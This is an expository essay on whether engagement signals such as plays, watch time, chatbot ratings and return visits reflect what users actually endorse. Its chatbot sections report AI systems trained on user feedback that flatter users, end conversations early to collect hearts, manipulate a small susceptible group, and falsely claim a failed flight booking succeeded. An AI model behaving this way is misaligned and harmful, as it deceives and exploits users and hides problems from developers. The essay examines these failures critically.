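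Enjoyment of the single song settles at 8 because satiation settles at 1, where each play adds as much as decay removes. A song that rests for a step between plays settles at about 9.33. Over ten steps, the first listener gains about 84 in total and the second about 95, but the service records ten plays for each of them. Counting plays per song would be even more misleading. The first listener's song would have ten plays and each of the second listener's songs only five, so a service that treated play counts as a measure of liking would rank the first listener's song highest, even though that listener enjoyed each play less on average.

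A service that measured enjoyment perfectly could still choose badly if it chose only for the next song. Suppose a listener will hear three songs and has a favourite with a base enjoyment of 10 and a second choice with a base of 8.8. Always playing whatever they would enjoy most at that moment means playing the favourite twice, for 10 and 9, and then the second choice for 8.8, a total of 27.8. Playing the second choice in the middle lets the favourite recover to 9.5 and raises the total to 28.3. Liu and colleagues prove that when all the options have the same base and respond to repetition in the same way, the short-sighted rule rotates through them and no other order does better.

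The model differs from ordinary diminishing returns within a session because enjoyment lost to repetition recovers during breaks. But repetition can never raise enjoyment above its base level, so the model leaves out the mere exposure effect. It also treats each option's satiation separately. If each video is an option, watching someone make pasta doesn't reduce the appeal of a pizza video, but if the option is "cooking", the two count as repeats. A company using the model would have to decide, without help from the formula, which definition is closer to its users' experience.

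### Ratings of the same comics in a different order

Four of the researchers who built the model later helped run an experiment with people, reported in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited American workers from an online task site to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9 straight after reading it. The team randomly assigned 40 of them to read the series in rotation and 38 to read all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have matched if order made no difference.

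The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the series were mixed. The researchers counted people who read comics every day as heavy readers and everyone else as light readers.

| Series | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Office | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |
| Gag | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Conservative politics | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
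| Liberal politics | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |

Across all readers, the differences for the family series and the two political ones were statistically significant by the paper's standard. How much people enjoy a kind of comic therefore seems to depend on what they read before it, even within half an hour, although many recommendation methods assume that it doesn't.

The difference between light and heavy readers is more surprising and less certain. Light readers preferred variety, as the satiation model would suggest, while heavy readers preferred blocks, perhaps because regular readers like to settle into one artist's style. But each of the four groups had only 16 to 23 people, and each person read in only one order. Ratings for all five series shifted in the same direction, which would also happen if the heavy readers who got blocks happened to be more generous raters.

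The researchers also asked afterwards whether the sequence had captured people's preferences well. In the mixed group 78% said yes, compared with 63% in the blocked group, which agrees with the ratings. The two measures didn't line up as well across five other groups, where readers either chose their own series or had an algorithm choose for them. Readers assigned to one algorithm gave an average rating of about 6.5, and 77% said yes. With another algorithm the average was about 6.2, but 80% said yes. The groups were small and Liu and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, so the mismatch may be due to chance. Still, people's ratings of individual comics won't necessarily add up to their judgment of the whole sequence.

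### Songs on repeat

Music gives the clearest records of people repeating a single item. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users of the streaming service Deezer. A song counted as played if it ran for at least 30 seconds and as skipped otherwise. After the first play, the chance that users would play a song rather than skip it rose until they had played it about ten times, and then fell.

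This matches the upside-down U from the laboratory, but the rise may have another cause. People who don't like a song mostly stop playing it after a few tries, so those still listening at the tenth play like it more on average, even if nobody's liking has grown. The later fall is better evidence of satiation, because it occurs among people who liked the song enough to play it ten times. It is unclear how steep the fall is, partly because the researchers removed the 1% of cases in which someone had played a song more than 57 times.

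Sguerra and colleagues point out that researchers and companies commonly treat more plays as a sign of stronger liking. Under one widely used rule, a song someone has played 40 times gets about four times the weight of one they have played 10 times, even if they have begun to skip it. A low count may mean that the listener dislikes the song, or that they haven't yet heard it often enough for their liking to peak.

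Researchers tried giving each play a weight that depended on how reliably people keep listening after that many plays and a gap of that length. In the best version for Deezer, the top ten recommendations contained 2.47% of the new songs that users went on to play, up from 2.39%. So correcting for repetition made behaviour slightly easier to predict, but the test doesn't show whether people enjoyed the recommendations more.

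Deezer users were especially likely to keep listening to a song when they replayed it immediately, and again when they replayed it about 24 hours later. This doesn't fit the simplest satiation model, in which enjoyment needs a break to recover, so people should skip immediate repeats more often. The likely reason is that people play a song on a loop when they are in the mood for it. We can therefore infer little from this about how people would respond if the service repeated a song without being asked, because their mood would no longer determine the timing.

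### When "satisfaction" means watch time

The most detailed field evidence on repeated kinds of video comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined over 34 million views by 7,176 users during a week in August 2020. They labelled each video with up to four of 31 category tags. People watched a smaller share of each video and spent less time in its comments when they watched many videos with the same tag in an hour, or two of them close together.

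Gao and colleagues conclude that overexposure lowers satisfaction. Boredom is a plausible explanation, but nobody assigned people to see similar videos, and swiping speed could explain part of the pattern. A viewer who sees 50 videos with the same tag in an hour can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. People who swipe quickly will therefore see more videos with any given tag, see them closer together, and finish fewer of them, whether or not repetition bores them. These users averaged about 680 views a day, so they must have done a lot of fast swiping.

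The recommender they built from these findings divides a person's interest in a video by 1 plus an overexposure term. Apart from scaling factors for the user and the video, each earlier video adds this amount to the term:

e^(−time since that video × difference between the videos / τ)

The constant τ sets how fast the effect fades. An earlier video that differs from the current one matters less as time passes. But for two identical videos the difference is zero, so the amount stays at 1 forever. Under this formula, a person who saw a clip last year is as tired of it as one who saw it a minute ago. That may not matter on an app that seldom shows the same clip twice, but it would be a strange assumption for music, which people often replay.

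A more basic problem is that the paper uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of a video that people watch and the time they spend in its comments. Both are measures of engagement, so the paper can't show satisfaction diverging from engagement. The ranking tests that counted time in the app as satisfaction had the same problem. Suppose a viewer watches 90% of their tenth dance video, waiting for a twist that never comes, and would rate it 2 out of 5. They then watch 40% of a recipe video, because the ingredients they need appear at the start, and would rate it 5. Measured by the share watched, the dance video would count as more than twice as satisfying.

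The recommender's evaluation doesn't avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues tested the recommender with simulated users and added a rule that makes these users leave when they see too many similar items. A system designed to avoid similar items will keep such users longer, regardless of how real people would feel.

The Deezer results have the same limit, although Sguerra and colleagues mostly write about interest, not satisfaction. A person may let a song run for 30 seconds because they are busy washing dishes. Both studies do show that some engagement measures diverge as repetition builds up. The number of views keeps growing while people watch less of each video or begin to skip. That is a good reason to distrust raw counts, and a company could act on it without running a survey. Finding out whether people are glad of what they finish requires asking them, as O'Brien and the comics researchers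 did.

### Variety can be tiring too

More variety may not help people who are tired of repetition. In *Fast-forward to boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht asked people how they felt after watching in different ways, and found that being free to switch to something else can make people more bored.

In one experiment, 140 American adults spent ten minutes watching dull videos and ten minutes watching interesting ones. They typically skipped ahead eight times during the dull videos and four times during the interesting ones. Separately, 231 students imagined watching with and without the option to switch or fast-forward. Most expected to be less bored if they had the option, and 81% said they would choose to have it.

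In five further experiments, participants went through both conditions in random order and rated their boredom from 1 to 7 after each.

| Participants and material | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 231 students, predictions only | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| 159 students, one video or seven shorter ones | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| 166 students, one video with or without fast-forward | 3.02 | 3.47 |
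| 174 students, their own choice on YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| 178 American adults, articles | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 175 American adults, videos | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The students expected switching to make them less bored, but other students who could switch were slightly more bored. In the two experiments with videos the researchers chose, they were also less satisfied and found the viewing less absorbing and meaningful. Everyone had ten minutes in each condition, so a company that counted minutes would have scored the two conditions the same, while one that counted videos started would have scored the switching condition higher, even though it was more boring.

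The effect was weaker elsewhere. On YouTube the difference in boredom was small, and satisfaction was almost identical. When switching was not allowed, students took about two minutes on average to pick their one video, so part of the benefit may have come from choosing carefully. The two samples of older American adults showed no overall difference. With articles, people were more bored in whichever condition came second, which suggests that the experiment was becoming tedious. The adults who watched videos felt more strongly that they were missing out on other videos when they could switch, though they were no more bored.

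Other evidence on whether boredom makes people switch is mixed. In *Boredom and Media Multitasking*, Drody, Ralph and colleagues (2022) used videos to make some people more bored than others, then gave everyone a demanding memory task during which they could also play an unrelated video. They found no direct evidence that boredom led people to play the video during the task. But the groups were equally bored after the task, so the difference in mood may not have lasted long enough to test the idea.

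Tam and Inzlicht's student results still complicate the comparison between stated and revealed preferences. The students who made predictions said they wanted the option to switch, and people who have it use it when they are bored. Both what people say in advance and what they do would therefore suggest that easy switching is good for viewers. If switching made them more bored, researchers would find out only by asking how they felt afterwards. O'Brien's participants also underrated staying with what they already had.

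In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) argue that novelty in recommendations also has a limit. They define exploration saturation as the point where showing a person more unfamiliar or varied items stops helping them and may begin to put them off. They compared four kinds of recommender using film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. As music recommendations became more varied, results got steadily worse with one standard method but improved and then levelled off with another. The film results changed less. People with short histories tended to reach the limit sooner, which is plausible because newcomers have less reason to trust an odd suggestion.

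This is weak evidence that novelty tires people. Ayiku and colleagues had no satisfaction ratings, so they measured usefulness by whether users carried on and whether a list of recommendations contained the next item the person chose. The choices came from existing records, so people weren't responding to these lists. A list spread over many genres will often miss someone's next choice because it has fewer items from the genre they usually pick, even though they might have enjoyed the list if they had seen it.

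The experiments in which people reported their feelings better support the idea that variety has drawbacks, though their results are also modest. The heavy comics readers rated comics higher when they were grouped in blocks, and the students were less bored with one video than with several. A feed that responded to satiation by changing the subject after every video could therefore tire people in a different way. It might work better to let a person stay with a subject for a while and then stop showing it for a time.

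### Coming back to the same app

Returning to a platform differs from repeating a song because the material is usually new. Someone who tires of one kind of video, such as dance, may open the app just as often to watch another kind, such as football, so a steady number of visits can't show whether they still enjoy the first kind.

Boredom can also keep people coming back. Tam and Inzlicht cite a study by Jonas Dora and colleagues in which people at work recorded their boredom and phone use every hour. People were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, but they reported being more bored afterward. This wasn't an experiment, so a dull afternoon could explain both the phone use and the boredom. *Connected by Boredom*, a review of research on boredom and technology use, describes a theory that people who often escape boredom with digital media may form a habit of reaching for it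 at the slightest hint of boredom. If that is right, people could visit more often while getting less relief from each visit.

The satiation model would predict that if people had had too much of an app, a long break should restore their enjoyment and lead them to use it more. But the people who left Facebook for four weeks in the 2018 experiment used it less afterwards. Their enjoyment may still have recovered, but showing that would require asking them about their first visits after the break.

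## Do chatbot ratings and return visits reflect what users endorse?

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, a developer who misreads a thumbs up can train it to write more of whatever earned it.

### How a rating becomes a habit

A reward model can learn from users' ratings as well as paid raters' choices, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, which can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

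The weight given to each signal matters for chatbots, as it does in a feed's ranking score. In a hypothetical example, a man asks a chatbot about his plan to open a second café, and the plan leaves out the rent.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main reward model | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total with ratings weighted at 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
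| Total with ratings weighted at 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The flattering reply scores highest once the weight on ratings exceeds about 0.67. On a feed, engineers could restore the old order at once by changing the weight back. In a chatbot, training makes the tendency to flatter part of the model, so it also affects people who have never rated a reply. Removing it requires more training or a return to an earlier version.

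### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

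OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a second, more specific explanation, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

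OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. Its automated evaluations also looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release because of impressions like the experts', even when user tests look good.

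The user test was a poor check on the training because it counted thumbs up, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that earn them. Asking people to choose between two replies has a similar weakness, since they are again judging what they have only just read. Facebook's test of ranking by predicted dismissals avoided this problem by using a separate survey.

Someone who trusts behavioural measures could reply that users also exposed the sycophancy, since OpenAI noticed it after two days of monitoring early use and feedback from a far larger group. People may like flattery at first but tire of it after several replies, in which case a longer test might have caught the problem. But OpenAI published no figures and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also released several changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from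 the ratings.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar experiment at Meta. Meta AI users could press and hold a chatbot reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training.

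| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%, but it also made the chatbot say goodbye repeatedly. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. The chatbot began ending conversations before users had finished. When one user kept typing gibberish, it replied with a new goodbye each time. The goodbyes worked like the cliffhangers in the earlier example with six videos.

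Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise the number of messages would probably have made it ask more. "Engagement" is therefore even less of a single quantity for chatbots than for feeds, and a developer who avoids maximising conversation length can still distort the replies by maximising approval.

Replies became more cheerful but stayed about the same length. Some people may well endorse talking to a more cheerful chatbot, so the extra hearts could still reflect a change they endorse. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes and considered the small loss of helpfulness a reasonable trade-off.

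Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose first-day heart rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days after starting. If 40% of users would otherwise be active then, 8% higher odds would make it about 42%. Users whose thumbs-up rate was 10 points higher had 5% higher odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like it may give more hearts and return more often regardless of any single reply. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn hearts will bring more people back. Even if it did, that would only show that two proxies for what users endorse agree with each other.

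### When a few people reward bad advice

Heart and thumb ratings are also averaged across people whose judgement differs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this could do to the most susceptible users. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users told the chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in.

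The model at first gave almost entirely unobjectionable advice. Within a few rounds of training on ratings from users who all rewarded encouragement, it was encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible and described those users in the background information as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

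A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate sound advice 0.8 on average. The other two rate it 0.3 but rate encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for the two, sound advice for the rest | 0.802 |

The 98 users never see the replies that the other two receive, so their ratings don't offset the gain, and a company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

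The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward them. It also used a small model that is now old. It still supports a narrower point, that a chatbot can get good average ratings while giving terrible advice to a few people if it can recognise them.

Williams and colleagues also simulated practical tasks, such as booking a flight, in which the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error themselves, and they gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Training on these ratings produced a chatbot that often claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The ratings were misleading because users gave them before they could find out whether they had a ticket, not because they were unusually gullible.

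### Advice that people like and the quarrel it leaves behind

Experiments with real people support part of this worry. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

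The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
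|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a human, or making its tone warmer or more neutral, made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. So a developer couldn't fix the problem just by making the chatbot sound less friendly.

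The effect was smallest in the live chats, which come closest to ordinary use, but it was still clear after a single conversation. In an exploratory analysis, the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The problem is largely one of missing information. Someone who heard only their own side repeated back could rate the conversation highly and still wish, on reflection, that the chatbot had asked what the other person was upset about.

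However, the live experiment did not establish who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that backed them may have saved them an apology they didn't owe. An unrepaired quarrel also harms the other person, which is different from failing to give the user what they endorse for their own use. The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after the chat, but didn't follow up to see who apologised, who came back to the chatbot, or who later regretted listening to it. Still, the ratings and the willingness to make amends moved in opposite directions, which is enough to show that approval can't be used as a measure of good advice about a conflict.

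### Ratings of conversations that people later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude) and elsewhere, searched ordinary chatbot conversations for ones that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In a mild case, a chatbot might agree too readily that someone's partner is manipulative; in a severe one, it might confirm an elaborate story of persecution.

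A language model classified about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. The researchers then classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and compared the thumbs-up rate for potentially distorting interactions with the sample average.

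| What the conversation affected | Thumbs up where the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs up where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The clearest cases of harm to users' actions involved people who sent a relative or romantic partner a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. One complained, "it wasn't me." Their low ratings suggest that a thumbs up given before they sent the message would have misled the developer.

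But the last column compares different conversations, each with only one overall rating, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds. The signs the researchers looked for often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings for values and actions are partly built into the definition. Someone who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and was delighted with the result would have been less likely to count as a case.

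The result for beliefs is a bigger problem for delayed ratings, because people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated the conversations well. They resemble Bob in the example from Carroll and colleagues, who approved of conspiracy theories because he had seen them. Hindsight feedback helps only if the person eventually finds out what went wrong.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so the high ratings in the middle column aren't just a result of people rating personal conversations higher than coding. Other explanations are harder to exclude. People who press the rating buttons may differ from those who don't, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

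The mix of rated conversations can also change. In this sample, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. Anthropic can't say why, but one possible reason is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them. A larger share of ratings would then come from personal conversations, where ratings seem least reliable, even if people's habits hadn't changed.

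The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers, as users' ratings seemed to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, collected 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best. If the model favoured disempowering answers, picking from more candidates should have produced more of them, but their share hardly changed. A company can therefore train a reward model that doesn't simply reproduce users' ratings, although this one didn't reduce the problem. The classification of answers was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

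Some of these users may also have wanted what they got. They asked Claude what to do or told it to write a message for them, and usually accepted the answer with little argument. A tired parent might endorse letting a chatbot word a difficult email to a school. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they say the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Their categories cover conversations where endorsement is in doubt, including some where users do endorse the result.

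### Romantic messages and longer conversations

The most striking figures on conversation length come from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot conversations had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and one user died by suicide. A language model labelled each message for features such as flattery, romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was conscious.

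The researchers then estimated how many messages followed each kind of message, adjusting for its position in the conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer.

The link between romantic talk and long conversations doesn't show that romance kept these people chatting. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for quick questions during the day, in conversations of six messages, and talks to it for sixty messages on nights when she can't sleep. If romance comes up only at night, romantic messages will predict long conversations even if sleeplessness is the only reason they are long. Length can also lead to romance, because a long conversation gives intimacy more time to develop. In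 these logs, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had, so users often initiated it.

The sample makes it even harder to generalize. It includes only people whose chatbot use had gone wrong and who were willing to share their logs, or whose families were. Many other people may exchange affectionate messages with a chatbot without harm, and they had no reason to volunteer. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for research that could establish causes. Trials that assign people to different chatbots for weeks are better suited to establishing causes.

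The logs show that people can have very long chatbot conversations that they or their families later judge harmful.

### What companies say they aim at

Chatbot companies often say they don't try to maximise time spent. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. In the same statement it said it also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI's case for using return visits as a proxy resembles the assumption Zuckerberg defended in court and has the same weakness. The café owner may come back because the advice was good or because nobody else is as enthusiastic about his plan.

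In March 2026, OpenAI moved to remove teaser-style endings from ChatGPT's replies, closing lines that hint at something interesting and leave the user to ask for it. A teaser can raise the number of messages without improving the answer, so removing it fits the stated aim of letting people finish and leave. Users can check this change for themselves, unlike a statement about what a company values. But they still can't tell from it how OpenAI weighs return visits against other measures when deciding whether to release an update.

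Anthropic comes closer to the idea of an endorsed preference in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and can happily rely on Claude for it. A student who has said she wants to improve her programming might not endorse that reliance, even if she asks for the same code and gives it the same thumbs up.

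That standard is hard to turn into a measurement. Among the evidence here, Anthropic's closest published attempt is the disempowerment study, which counts warning signs in transcripts but doesn't include people's own views of their reliance. For OpenAI, the account of the GPT-4o update gives the most detail on what the company measured in practice: ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, all of which record immediate approval or behaviour. That account predates the August statement, so OpenAI may have changed its methods since.

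The chat logs also don't show whether companies keep to their aims. Moore and colleagues point out that their participants encountered behaviour linked to longer conversations, whatever the developers had intended. But 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and the researchers stopped collecting logs in January 2026, before the change to teaser endings. They also found sycophancy in conversations with the newer GPT-5. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models, though it hasn't disappeared.

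### When users can check the answer

Most of this evidence is about personal advice and companionship, but much chatbot use is more practical. A programmer who asks why a script crashes can run the corrected version within a minute. If it works, a thumbs up is well informed, and so is a decision to come back with another script. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. For tasks like this, there is good reason to trust ratings and return visits, because users know what they wanted and soon find out whether they got it.

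Such tasks are common. Software development came up in about 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample, and its rate of disempowerment potential was close to zero. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, about 9.5%, but made up less than 8% of conversations. Judging all chatbot ratings by the worst personal conversations would give too much weight to a small share of use.

A low rate of disempowerment doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, though. Code can run perfectly when a user rates it and still contain a security hole that nobody finds until the following year. The simulated booking assistant was doing a practical job, and its users rewarded it for lying. The accuracy of a rating depends on how much the user can check before giving it, which varies within every subject. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a wedding speech can judge the result immediately, even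 though the speech is personal.

The same reasoning applies to return visits. If a chatbot has given a programmer working code for months, and she keeps using it when she could easily switch to a rival, that is good evidence that it is useful to her.

Averaging ratings across practical and personal conversations can hide a problem. Suppose 90% of rated conversations are practical and 80% of those get a thumbs up, while the other 10% are personal and 70% of those do. An update that doesn't improve practical help but flatters people in personal conversations might raise that 70% to 85%. The overall figure would rise from 79% to 80.5%, and the developer would see a modest improvement that came entirely from the conversations where ratings are least trustworthy. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this without a new survey. Han and colleagues could see where Meta's extra hearts came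 from only because they had broken the results down by type of use.

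## How liking, attachment and wellbeing change over weeks of chatbot use

Someone who rates a chatbot highly on the first day may, by the end of the month, be bored with it, feel unable to do without it, or both. Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can crave the next bet while enjoying each one less. Return visits are mainly evidence of wanting, so a developer who relied on them could miss that users had stopped enjoying the chatbot. It takes weeks to test whether this happens, and several trials have now run that long.

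### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey about a month later. Everyone talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

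The researchers created the versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote each reply. Adding more of it made the replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them less so. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in the user's life. Two versions were more relationship-seeking than the ordinary model, and two were less.

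The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or UK policy. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it once a week.

| Rating out of 100 | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change over the month |
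|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell overall, and faster with warmer versions |

"Engaging" here is a rating of how interesting people found the chatbot, not how much they used it. The gap between the warm and cold versions shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points between the first and the twentieth conversation, while ratings of the cold, businesslike versions rose by nearly 4.

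The moderately warm version scored highest for engagement and attachment, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate the warmth of 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025. On a scale where the ordinary Llama model is 0 and the moderately warm version is 0.5, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, which was already fairly close to the level with the strongest effects.

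### What training on first impressions gets wrong

Developers usually train chatbots on judgements of single replies or short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such judgements overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. But people still found the warm versions more engaging after twenty conversations, so a developer who considered only that rating would have chosen a warm version in either the first week or the last.

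The overestimate matters more when warmth makes a chatbot worse in other ways. Suppose that making a chatbot warmer lowers the quality of its advice by 6 points, and a developer gives quality and engagingness equal weight. The warmer chatbot wins by 5 points (11 − 6) when judged by first conversations, but loses by 2 points (4 − 6) by the twentieth.

A downside of this kind is plausible. When the researchers tested the model on standard questions, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one, both slightly beyond the range they used with participants. People in the trial still found warm and cold versions equally helpful, perhaps because a chatbot that agrees with you can feel as helpful as one that gives good advice. It is also unclear whether people grew tired of the friendliness or the flattery, since the warm versions were friendlier and probably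 also flattered them more.

A much smaller trial shows a similar gap between first impressions and lasting effects. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, studied a chatbot that gave people feedback on their food diaries. In a quick test, 20 people compared its fixed messages with versions that a language model had reworded, and preferred the reworded ones about 65% of the time. Over seven weeks of real use, people who received reworded messages didn't use the chatbot significantly more than those who received the fixed ones.

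Collecting ratings later would help, but a company that did so would miss the bored users who had already left. Kirk and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, since they paid participants and 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end. If half the users of a commercial chatbot lose interest and stop opening it, the ratings in week four come only from the other half, and can rise even though the average person likes the chatbot less. A developer would need to survey people who had left as well.

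### Sadness when the conversations end

The trial's main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Across all versions, agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week.

Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks, the statement referred to a two-day break. People may therefore have given higher scores because a permanent loss is sadder than a short break, not because they had grown more attached. For example, if a man scores 30 in each of the first three weeks and 42 in the last, a straight line fitted to his scores rises by 3.6 points a week, even though his score didn't change until the final week.

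Everyone faced the same ending, so the final week can't fully explain why sadness rose faster with the warmer versions. But a warm chatbot could make the ending harder without having made people want to use it more in the weeks before.

Attachment can also deepen for good reasons. Kirk and colleagues point out that old friends may find each other less exciting over time and still matter more to each other. They doubt that this happened in their study, because people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks went on.

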